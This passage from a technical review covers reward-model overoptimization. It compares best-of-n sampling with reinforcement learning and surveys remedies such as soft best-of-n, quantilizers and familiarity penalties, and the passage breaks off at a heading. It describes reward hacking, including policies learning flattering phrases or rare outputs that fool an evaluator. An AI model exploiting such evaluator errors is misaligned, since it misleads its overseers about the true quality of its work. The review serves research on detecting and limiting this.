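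The models were small and the reward model was not trained specifically to check mathematics, so the figures are not a forecast for the best current systems. But they show that the decline can be large at sample sizes developers can easily use.

### Pressing less hard on the ranking

The right remedy depends on why the evaluator fails. If very high scores are unreliable in general, the system should rely less on the top of the ranking. If the evaluator misjudges particular kinds of output, the system should discount those and keep trusting the rest. How well each proposed remedy works is therefore some evidence about the cause.

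Soft best-of-n is based on the first diagnosis. It draws $n$ outputs and picks one at random, giving output $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its proxy score. With $\beta = 0$, every output has the same chance. As $\beta$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, showed how this limits optimization. With scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most

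$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

As $n$ grows, this bound approaches $\beta$, so additional samples have less and less effect, good or bad. A system with $\beta = 2$ can never move more than 2 nats from its base policy, while ordinary best-of-256 can move up to about 4.5 nats.

Aminian and colleagues tested softening on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with a language model as the judge of harmlessness. They sampled up to 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and compared a strong reward model with a weak one. With the weak model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large $n$, and softening reduced the loss. The loss was small even without softening, since the judge's average scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. In their theory, softening hurts when the reward model is accurate, because it sometimes passes over the best answer.

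Softening made a larger difference in Khalaf and colleagues' planted-error experiment. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\beta$ had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward, even when only the top 5% of summaries were in the wrong order. But a good $\beta$ depends on the errors in the reward model, so choosing one requires true scores for at least a sample of outputs.

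Khalaf and colleagues proposed another adjustable method, Best-of-Poisson. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Varying $\mu$ gives a smooth range of policies with a nearly optimal tradeoff between proxy score and KL divergence. At the same average proxy score, their divergence exceeds the theoretical optimum by at most about 0.007 nats.

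That efficiency concerns the proxy score only. With a flawed reward model, the true score under Best-of-Poisson also rises and then falls as $\mu$ increases, so the method needs a way to choose $\mu$. This is the job of HedgeTune, from the same paper. HedgeTune takes a set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores, estimates how the true score varies with the proxy percentile, and looks for the setting where a further increase would bring no gain. For best-of-n it solves

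$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side is the slope of $f(n)$. In the toy example above, the solution is about 12.5, which matches the tie between 12 and 13 samples.

But a slope of zero can also mark a minimum. For the counterexample with three terms, the equation has solutions near n = 4 and n = 26, and the second is the worst choice in that region. In the grokking regime, the only solution is a minimum. A developer who has true scores for a large set of outputs can avoid this problem by computing the whole curve and choosing the n where it is highest.

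HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. They might come from human experts or from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every query. The calibration sample must also include enough highly ranked outputs. A sample of 100 scored outputs would probably include none from the top 0.1%, where most picks come from at n = 1,000. Because the result is an average over prompts, sampling can stop too late on one prompt and too early on another.

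### Limiting how common any output can become

A developer may want to limit the number of samples without measuring the true-score curve. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what is possible when the developer knows only the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on ordinary outputs of the base policy.

A reward model can have low error on ordinary outputs and still produce terrible results when used for search. Suppose it scores all but one in 10,000 answers correctly, and gives that one the top score of 1 when its true score is 0. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 picks a bad answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time.

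Best-of-$n$ sampling makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as before, so it multiplies the evaluator's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, by at most $n$. The average error of the selected outputs is therefore at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. If $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.1 at $n = 100$ and reaches 1, the entire range of scores, at $n = 10{,}000$.

The benefit of search depends on how often the base policy produces good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this by comparing the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a better policy $\pi^\star$ that one would like to match. Their coverage coefficient is

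$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If the better policy always gives the same excellent answer, and the base policy gives it 1% of the time, then $C = 100$. A larger coefficient means worse coverage, because the system has to search longer to find such an answer.

Ignoring constants and a logarithm, and with scores between 0 and 1, their guarantee for best-of-n is that its true score falls short of the better policy's by no more than

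$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks with more samples because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows as the search reaches rarer outputs. This upper limit alone doesn't prove that performance declines, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, even though the base policy covers good answers well.

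They then compared best-of-n with the best that any selection method could achieve. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Best-of-n can come close to this limit under a stricter coverage condition, in which no answer is more than a modest number of times as common under $\pi^\star$ as under the base policy. Under the ordinary condition, it can fail to come close even with the best choice of $n$, because a larger $n$ finds more good answers but also allows rare outputs to become more common.

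Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws $n$ answers and gives each answer with a proxy score $s$ above a cutoff $\lambda$ a weight of $(s-\lambda)/\beta$. Answers below the cutoff get no weight. The system computes $\lambda$ from the proxy scores so that the average weight is 1, then samples an answer with probability proportional to its weight.

For example, if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.02$, the cutoff is 0.8 and the highest weight is 10. The top answers become at most ten times as common as in the base policy, whether the system draws 100 samples or a million. More samples only bring the result closer to this fixed target.

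With the best $\beta$, InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee matches the theoretical limit up to a constant and doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. Actual performance can still decline from above the guaranteed level, but not below it. On GSM8K, with several base models and the OASST reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains.

The best $\beta$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$, but a developer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$ and so has to tune $\beta$ on examples with true scores, though the choice no longer depends on the computing budget. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative. They note that it avoids the decline but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$, since it treats all unusual answers alike, including the good ones.

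Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a simpler way to impose the same kind of limit. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Every output in that fraction becomes exactly $1/q$ times as common as before, and the rest disappear. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

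Picking from the top 10% can therefore raise the average harm done by an answer at most tenfold, wherever the evaluator's errors lie. The same limit applies to any other undesirable quantity, such as the amount by which the evaluator overrates an answer.

Best-of-10 stays within the same tenfold limit, but its picks have an average proxy percentile of only 91%, compared with 93% for the pessimism example above and 95% for the quantilizer. The quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score possible under this limit.

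To use the bound, a developer needs to know that the base policy is safe enough on average. If the base policy causes a serious accident once in a million answers, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes one at most once in 100,000 answers, and the developer must decide whether that is acceptable. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the higher proxy scores bring any real improvement.

### Penalizing unusual answers

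The second diagnosis is that particular kinds of output fool the evaluator. Regularized best-of-n addresses this by subtracting a penalty from each answer's proxy score before choosing the highest. Ichihara and colleagues compared three penalties, using up to 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. They selected answers with five reward models and used a sixth as the true score.

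The first penalty was for answers that the base policy was unlikely to write. The researchers tuned its strength on separate prompts, and the tuning always chose the weakest setting available. Even at that setting, the method won only 14% to 50% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n. One likely reason is that language models assign higher probabilities to shorter texts, so the penalty favored short answers regardless of their quality.

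The second penalty was an answer's average distance from the other samples, calculated from lists of numbers that a separate model produced to represent each answer's meaning. In most comparisons the penalty made little difference, with win rates between 49% and 53%, but on prompts about harmlessness its win rates were 62% and 57% with two reward models.

The evaluators were also weakest in those cases. The evaluator with the 62% win rate had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the true score on these prompts. A randomly chosen answer beat its best-of-n pick 53% of the time, and the most typical answer, chosen without any reward model, beat it 57% of the time. The strongest of the five reward models had correlations of 0.60 to 0.75, and the penalty brought it no improvement.

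The third method simply penalized very short answers and won between 50% and 55% of comparisons, a modest gain. All three methods need prompts with true scores to tune the strength of the penalty. The second also has to compare every pair of answers, about 8,000 pairs for 128 answers and half a million for 1,000.

Yu and colleagues' method, which they call caution, uses the reward model's internal representations to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They trained a small second network to predict one of these representations, using the base model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for others. The method multiplies the network's prediction error by a weight and subtracts the result from the proxy score.

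They tested the reward model alone, the familiarity measure alone, and the two combined. Each cell below gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 samples, in percent.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

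On GSM8K, the combination lost 1.5 points between its peak and 512 samples, compared with nearly 8 for the reward model alone. Its accuracy at 512 samples was also higher than the reward model's peak, so using the reward model alone and stopping at the best $n$ could not have matched it. The gain supports the second diagnosis, because the method still searched widely and discounted only the answers that looked unfamiliar.

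Further tests suggest that the type of familiarity matters. When the second network had to predict the output of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's own representations, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 75%. A larger predictor made more accurate predictions than a small one but did slightly worse. It also predicted the representations of unfamiliar answers well, so its errors no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones.

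The penalty doesn't detect reasoning mistakes directly. In the laundry problem, it moved the wrong answer from first place to 996th, probably because that answer lacked the required final line with the result. The short correct answer that the reward model had ranked 976th came first. On a benchmark that asks for a fixed format, answers with a familiar form also tend to be correct. A well-formatted answer with a subtle error might get no penalty.

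Training the predictor requires prompts and samples but no true scores, so it takes fewer resources than most of the alternatives. A fairly wide range of weights worked well on GSM8K, but the best weight is higher when the reward model is less reliable, and measuring its reliability requires true scores.

On the other two benchmarks, familiarity alone did better than the combination, even though the predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. The difference was greatest on BIG-Bench Hard, where adding the reward model cut accuracy at 512 samples from 22.1% to 11.0%. Discounting unfamiliar answers can help when an evaluator scores familiar ones correctly, but here the reward model's scores were misleading on the task as a whole.

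## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

A developer can also use a reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Each update makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch, so small changes accumulate. Best-of-n uses the same reward model to choose among answers from a base policy that never changes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later researchers have often reused their set-up.

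### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the true score of thousands of answers would normally take a lot of paid human judgment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true score. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they recorded the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

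Both methods started from the same base policy, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on human-written answers. Best-of-n used up to 60,000 samples, which corresponds to about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The main runs had no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Each reward model's scores were shifted to give the base policy an average of zero, so a score measures improvement over the base policy.

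One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy model picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the gold model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34 while the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. With 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So for a single prompt, the gold score changes unevenly as the number of samples grows, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

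### Two curves and their peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the true scores followed smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, $a$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

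The true score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with a true score of } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad \text{with a true score of } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

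The formulas also differ in how quickly the gain disappears after the peak. Best-of-n returns to the level of the base policy at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning returns to that level at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its KL divergence.

The following table uses invented constants: $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning.

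| KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 55 | about 10²⁴ | – | 1.11 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and reinforcement learning at 55. With these constants, a developer would prefer best-of-n if they compared the methods at 4 nats, but reinforcement learning if they compared them at 9.

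Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, which cannot be right, so it probably fails at very small distances. The researchers tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which removes the problem, but that version extrapolated much worse to larger distances.

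They explain the two constants using two types of Goodhart effect. Proxy scores rise roughly in a straight line with $d$, and the initial true-score slope $a$ is lower than the slope of that line. They attribute the difference to regressional Goodhart, meaning selection for noise. They attribute most of the downward bend $b$ to extremal Goodhart, where the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The experiment didn't test this division separately, but a decline in the true score rules out equal, normally distributed noise as the only source of error.

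Larger reward models gave higher peaks with both methods. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, and nearly all the benefit came from a smaller $b$. More training comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better. But the two policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for both. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers commonly add to reinforcement learning to prevent overoptimization, didn't improve the true score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point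 sooner, as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A developer can also interrupt training, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, that distances add up, and that the constants stay the same. Each round then contributes $(d/k)(a - b\ln(d/k))$, and the total is

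$$d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

The gain over a single round is $b\,d\ln k$. With the invented constants above, four rounds would raise the true score at 55 nats from 1.11 to 2.64. Gao and colleagues derived this gain from their formula but did not test it, and the result can't hold for very large $k$, because the formula fails at small distances.

### Per nat or per point of proxy score

Best-of-n improves and overoptimizes faster per nat of KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. By this measure, runtime search exposes more of the evaluator's errors, but KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, as Gao and colleagues conclude.

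Best-of-n changes only how often each proxy percentile occurs, because answers with nearly equal scores keep nearly the same relative frequency. Any other policy with the same mix of percentiles has a KL divergence at least as large as that of best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can also change wording, layout and other habits that don't affect the score, and these changes add to its KL divergence.

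For example, suppose the base policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training raises this to 99%. That change alone moves the policy 4.5 nats from the base policy, as far as best-of-240 does, even if the opening word has no effect on the reward model's score. Suppose another trained policy is already 4.5 nats from the base policy, and its proxy score overstates its true score by 0.4 points, or 0.09 points per nat. If it also learns to open with "Certainly", its distance doubles and the error falls to about 0.04 points per nat, even though the quality of its answers hasn't changed.

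KL divergence can also mislead in the other direction, since a very small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior substantially. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper for reward models, argues that best-of-n is better seen as a way to use more computation at answering time than as an alternative to training, but it still gives KL distance as an example of a valid way to compare best-of-n with PPO. KL distance measures how far each policy has moved, but not how strongly each has been optimized against the reward model.

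The proxy score is a more natural basis for comparison because both methods optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted true score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Early in optimization, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and true score, so it needed a higher proxy score to reach the same true score. This was the case even though its error per nat was lower. It later peaked at a higher true score than best-of-n.

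In this experiment, reinforcement learning gave better answers than best-of-n when each method was at its best setting, though the developer again needs true scores to find those settings. Overshooting is easier to correct with best-of-n because the developer can lower $n$ immediately, whereas with reinforcement learning they have to return to an earlier saved version of the policy.

### Exploits that sampling cannot find

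The two methods also differ in which errors they can reach. Take an exploit, an answer that the reward model wrongly scores above all others, and let the base policy write it with probability $p$. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the samples, which has probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.001, best-of-1,000 returns the exploit about 63% of the time. If $p$ is $10^{-12}$, even best-of-60,000 returns it less than once in ten million queries, so in practice the base policy protects the user from that exploit.

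A trained policy lacks this protection. A policy that always gave the second exploit would have a KL divergence of $\ln 10^{12}$, or about 28 nats, from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so an ordinary training run can reach divergences that would take best-of-n trillions of samples.

Reinforcement learning learns only from answers that the policy writes, so it would not find a one-in-a-trillion answer either. It needs a series of smaller improvements to reach one. Suppose the exploit is an answer containing twelve flattering phrases, the base policy includes each with probability 0.1 independently of the others, and the reward model adds a little for every phrase. All twelve then appear with probability $10^{-12}$. Best-of-1,000 usually returns an answer with five or six of them.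 Training rewards each phrase separately, so each becomes more likely. Once every phrase has a probability of 0.5, the full set appears about once in 4,000 answers, and at 0.9 it appears in 28% of them. By then the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 21 nats.

Training can't approach an exploit gradually if the reward model gives no partial credit for getting close. If one particular string of random characters gets an extremely high score and similar strings get nothing, training is about as unlikely to find it as best-of-n is. Other exploits fall between these cases because they are rare, but common enough for training to find by chance. Best-of-1,000 finds a one-in-a-million exploit in about 0.1% of queries. A training run that samples 3 million answers has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and if the same trick works on many prompts, training can make it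 common on all of them.

### The same comparison with human judges

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *AlpacaFarm* with human preferences and human judges. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 example answers, collected human choices between pairs of its outputs, and trained a reward model on those choices. For 805 instructions, crowdworkers then compared each method's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

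| Method | Preferred to Davinci003 by people |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 44.3% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% |
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Training on best-of-n outputs | 45.7% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher again, by 4.4 points, which is slightly less than two standard errors if the two measurements are independent. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers used a more random sampling setting for best-of-n than for the trained policies. Best-of-16 scored 51%, so drawing 64 times as many samples did not improve the score. With both best-of-n and PPO, people's approval rose and then fell as optimization continued, so overoptimization is not just an artifact of using a gold model.

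The last row of the table is for a policy trained to imitate the answers that best-of-n selected. It kept only 1.4 of the 6.4 points that best-of-n gained. A search's benefit evidently does not transfer automatically to a policy, and PPO's advantage cannot come merely from storing best-of-n's results in advance.

Dubois and colleagues also simulated the human judges with language models. When they used 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the choices at random, both methods overoptimized, much as they had with people. When they used GPT-4 with a single prompt, which gave very consistent choices, neither method overoptimized and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. The ranking of the two methods therefore depended on how noisy the training labels were. But Gao and colleagues found declines even with labels that always followed the gold model, so noise isn't necessary for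 a decline.

The people in this experiment also had a bias, tending to prefer longer answers. The average length rose from 278 characters for the base policy to 570 with best-of-16 and about 640 with PPO, so some of PPO's lead may come from longer answers rather than more useful ones.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods dispense with the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known, trains the policy on pairs of answers, using the usual preference formula but with the policy itself supplying the score:

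$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

An answer's implicit score is therefore high if the trained policy $\pi$ is more likely to produce it than the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports overoptimization even in methods such as DPO, which give the policy no external score to exploit. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When they let the policy move far from the reference model, the best results often came after only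 a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the three methods.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. But their curve for best-of-n, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well. So the shape of a measured curve is weak evidence about which method produced it.

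Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of comparisons relative to the number of possible answers. Their simplest example has three possible answers. One comparison favors the first answer over the second, another favors the second over the first, and the third answer appears in no comparison. The training objective then requires only that the policy give the first two answers equal probability. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets this requirement as well as one that gives nearly all of it to the third answer.

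In a small simulated environment, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. A policy can therefore shift toward unfamiliar sequences without searching at decision time or using a separate evaluator that overrates them.

### Correct rankings with unhelpful scores

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the top answer's score rises from 1.1 to 1,000, the choice stays the same. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, so it is sensitive to errors that change those differences without changing the order.

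Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this with reward models that rank every pair of answers correctly. Such a model is always optimal for best-of-n, because it picks the truly best answer among the samples. In reinforcement learning it can still be nearly useless. If it gives almost the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, training gets hardly any signal about which way to move. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

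$$\big(\text{variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is over the starting policy's own answers. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

The end result of training with a KL penalty shows a similar effect. Ideally, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the base policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and a worse one otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the answers score 1 and 0, the trained policy gives the best answer 60% of the time. If they score 0.51 and 0.50, it gives the best answer only 1.05% of the time, although the ranking is the same. Best-of-100 returns the best answer 63% of the time in both cases. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help with a reward model whose scores differ widely only among answers the policy almost never writes.

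Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, after putting all the scores on the same scale. One reward model had perfect accuracy but a low variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The less accurate reward model improved the true score faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true score itself. With longer training, the true score leveled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

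This is slow improvement rather than overoptimization, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is more easily misled. It does mean that a single accuracy figure cannot predict how a reward model will perform in both uses. Measured accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. A reward model trained entirely on other models' answers was 76% accurate on answers of that kind and only 59% on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

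### Where the error lies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a set of five outputs, which is small enough to calculate exactly what each method does. It tests two flawed evaluators. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and Proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Base probability | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
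| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has an average true score of 0.31. With Proxy A, best-of-n raises the average to 0.68 at n = 8, because eight samples usually include the excellent output c and often miss the overrated outputs d and e. The average then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 1,000. With Proxy B, best-of-n lowers the average to 0.18 at n = 2, and at n = 8 it nearly always returns the worthless output a.

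Wahi also calculates an idealized form of training, which multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 20. As $\lambda$ increases, the resulting policy's true score under Proxy A peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40, while under Proxy B it falls from the start. At their peaks under Proxy A, this policy and best-of-8 are both between 1.1 and 1.2 nats from the base policy. Gao and colleagues' large difference in KL divergence does not appear here because idealized training makes no changes that are irrelevant to the score. This suggests that the difference came from how PPO changes a neural network rather than from the goal of maximizing a proxy score.

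The model's third method, a rough stand-in for changing a prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With Proxy A, it ends at a true score of 0.60, better than the other two methods at their strongest settings, because it can't concentrate probability on the rare output e. With Proxy B, it ends at 0.04. Restricting how far a method can shift probability helps against rare exploits but gives little protection against one that the base policy already produces half the time.

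Another of Wahi's examples has three equally likely outputs, all worth nothing, but the evaluator wrongly scores the second at 1. One policy moves 0.28 nats by shifting probability to the first output, and its average overestimate drops from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy moves only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, by making the second output slightly more common, but its overestimate rises to 0.40.

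KL divergence does set an upper limit on the damage if the evaluator's errors are bounded. When the difference between the largest and the smallest error is $M$, the average overestimate can grow by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}}$$

relative to the base policy. For $M = 1$, the limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it reaches 1, the whole range, and is no longer informative. The limit holds for search and training alike, but most of the policies in these experiments have moved too far for it to help.

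Because the model has only five outputs and uses no neural networks, it cannot show how often real evaluators resemble Proxy A or Proxy B. It does show that methods can rank differently under different reward models.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No language-model experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Gao and colleagues' comparison, which used one proxy for both methods and a separate true score. *APLOT* (2025) is the closest in design. It trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used a 27-billion-parameter gold model to score best-of-n results. It also ran PPO, but it was designed to test a new way of training reward models and did not compare PPO with best-of-n.

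Two papers on image generation compare the methods more directly. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) found that reinforcement learning's advantage over best-of-n shrank or reversed as best-of-n drew more images per prompt from the base model, up to 128. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) instead found that one image from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched or beat best-of-n. Both papers used the evaluation score itself to pick the best image, which left no gap between proxy and true score, so neither result shows how the methods respond to an evaluator's errors.

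*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared best-of-n sampling from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version of the same model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The training reward was an automatic score from an object detector that checks whether the image contains the requested objects, colors and positions. On 258 new prompts, single images from the base model were correct 27% of the time, and single images from the trained model 55%. Best-of-16 from the base model, which kept the image with the highest training score, reached 43%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 67% of the prompts, so the highest-scoring image was often wrong even when a correct one was available.

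The same imperfect evaluator therefore gave better results when used for training than when used to choose among 16 images. This may be because training combines the scores of many images, so mistakes about individual images partly cancel, whereas best-of-n acts on each mistake directly. The size of the advantage is uncertain because two automatic judges decided which images were correct, and one of them was a detector much like the evaluator used for training.

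Bhatnagar measured how much the choice of judge matters, using a different picker, a model that answers questions about images. On all 398 prompts, people put best-of-16 behind one image from the trained model by 5.5 points. The detector judge put it behind by about 11 points, and a judge of the same kind as the picker put it ahead by half a point. Compared with people, each judge favored the method that had optimized against an evaluator like itself. The detector judge recognized 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images. The question-answering judge wrongly accepted 35% of the faulty best-of-16 images, compared with 19% of the trained model's faulty images.

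The study also measured the effect described in the argument about rare outputs, but for successes instead of exploits. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. Given 1,024 attempts at each of those 20 prompts, the base model solved 10. Training had therefore made some outputs routine that did not appear in 1,024 samples from the base model. Most of the 10 prompts it still failed asked for an unusual arrangement, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

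## Searching step by step through a language model's reasoning

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, whereas beam search scores partial solutions after every step of reasoning. With a beam width of 4 and four possible next steps for each partial solution, beam search keeps the four highest-scoring of 16 candidates and permanently discards the other 12.

Searching step by step can greatly reduce the sampling needed to find a correct solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is right, so best-of-16 succeeds at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect evaluator. Beam search that scores 16 candidates at each step generates the same number of steps, 160, but with a perfect evaluator it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, because it needs only one correct candidate at each step.

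He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, proved a version of this advantage for a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the base policy's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. As solutions get longer, finding the right one can become exponentially harder for best-of-n, but only polynomially harder for their search. The proof assumes that the correct path is always more probable than any other path of the same length. They also constructed a case that violates this assumption, in which a beam of width 1 drops the correct path at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

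Step-by-step search also gives an imperfect evaluator more chances to reject a correct path. If a correct path survives each selection 95% of the time, it survives ten selections only about 60% of the time. Best-of-n scores complete solutions, so later steps may show that an odd-looking third step makes sense. Beam search may discard the path at the third step, before the model generates the later ones.

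The surviving paths also become more alike, because continuations of one high-scoring partial solution can fill several places. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity as one minus the average overlap in wording between solutions to the same problem. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, independent samples scored 0.49 and beam search solutions scored 0.15. Solutions that share most of their steps probably share their mistakes too.

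### Wider beams with two kinds of score

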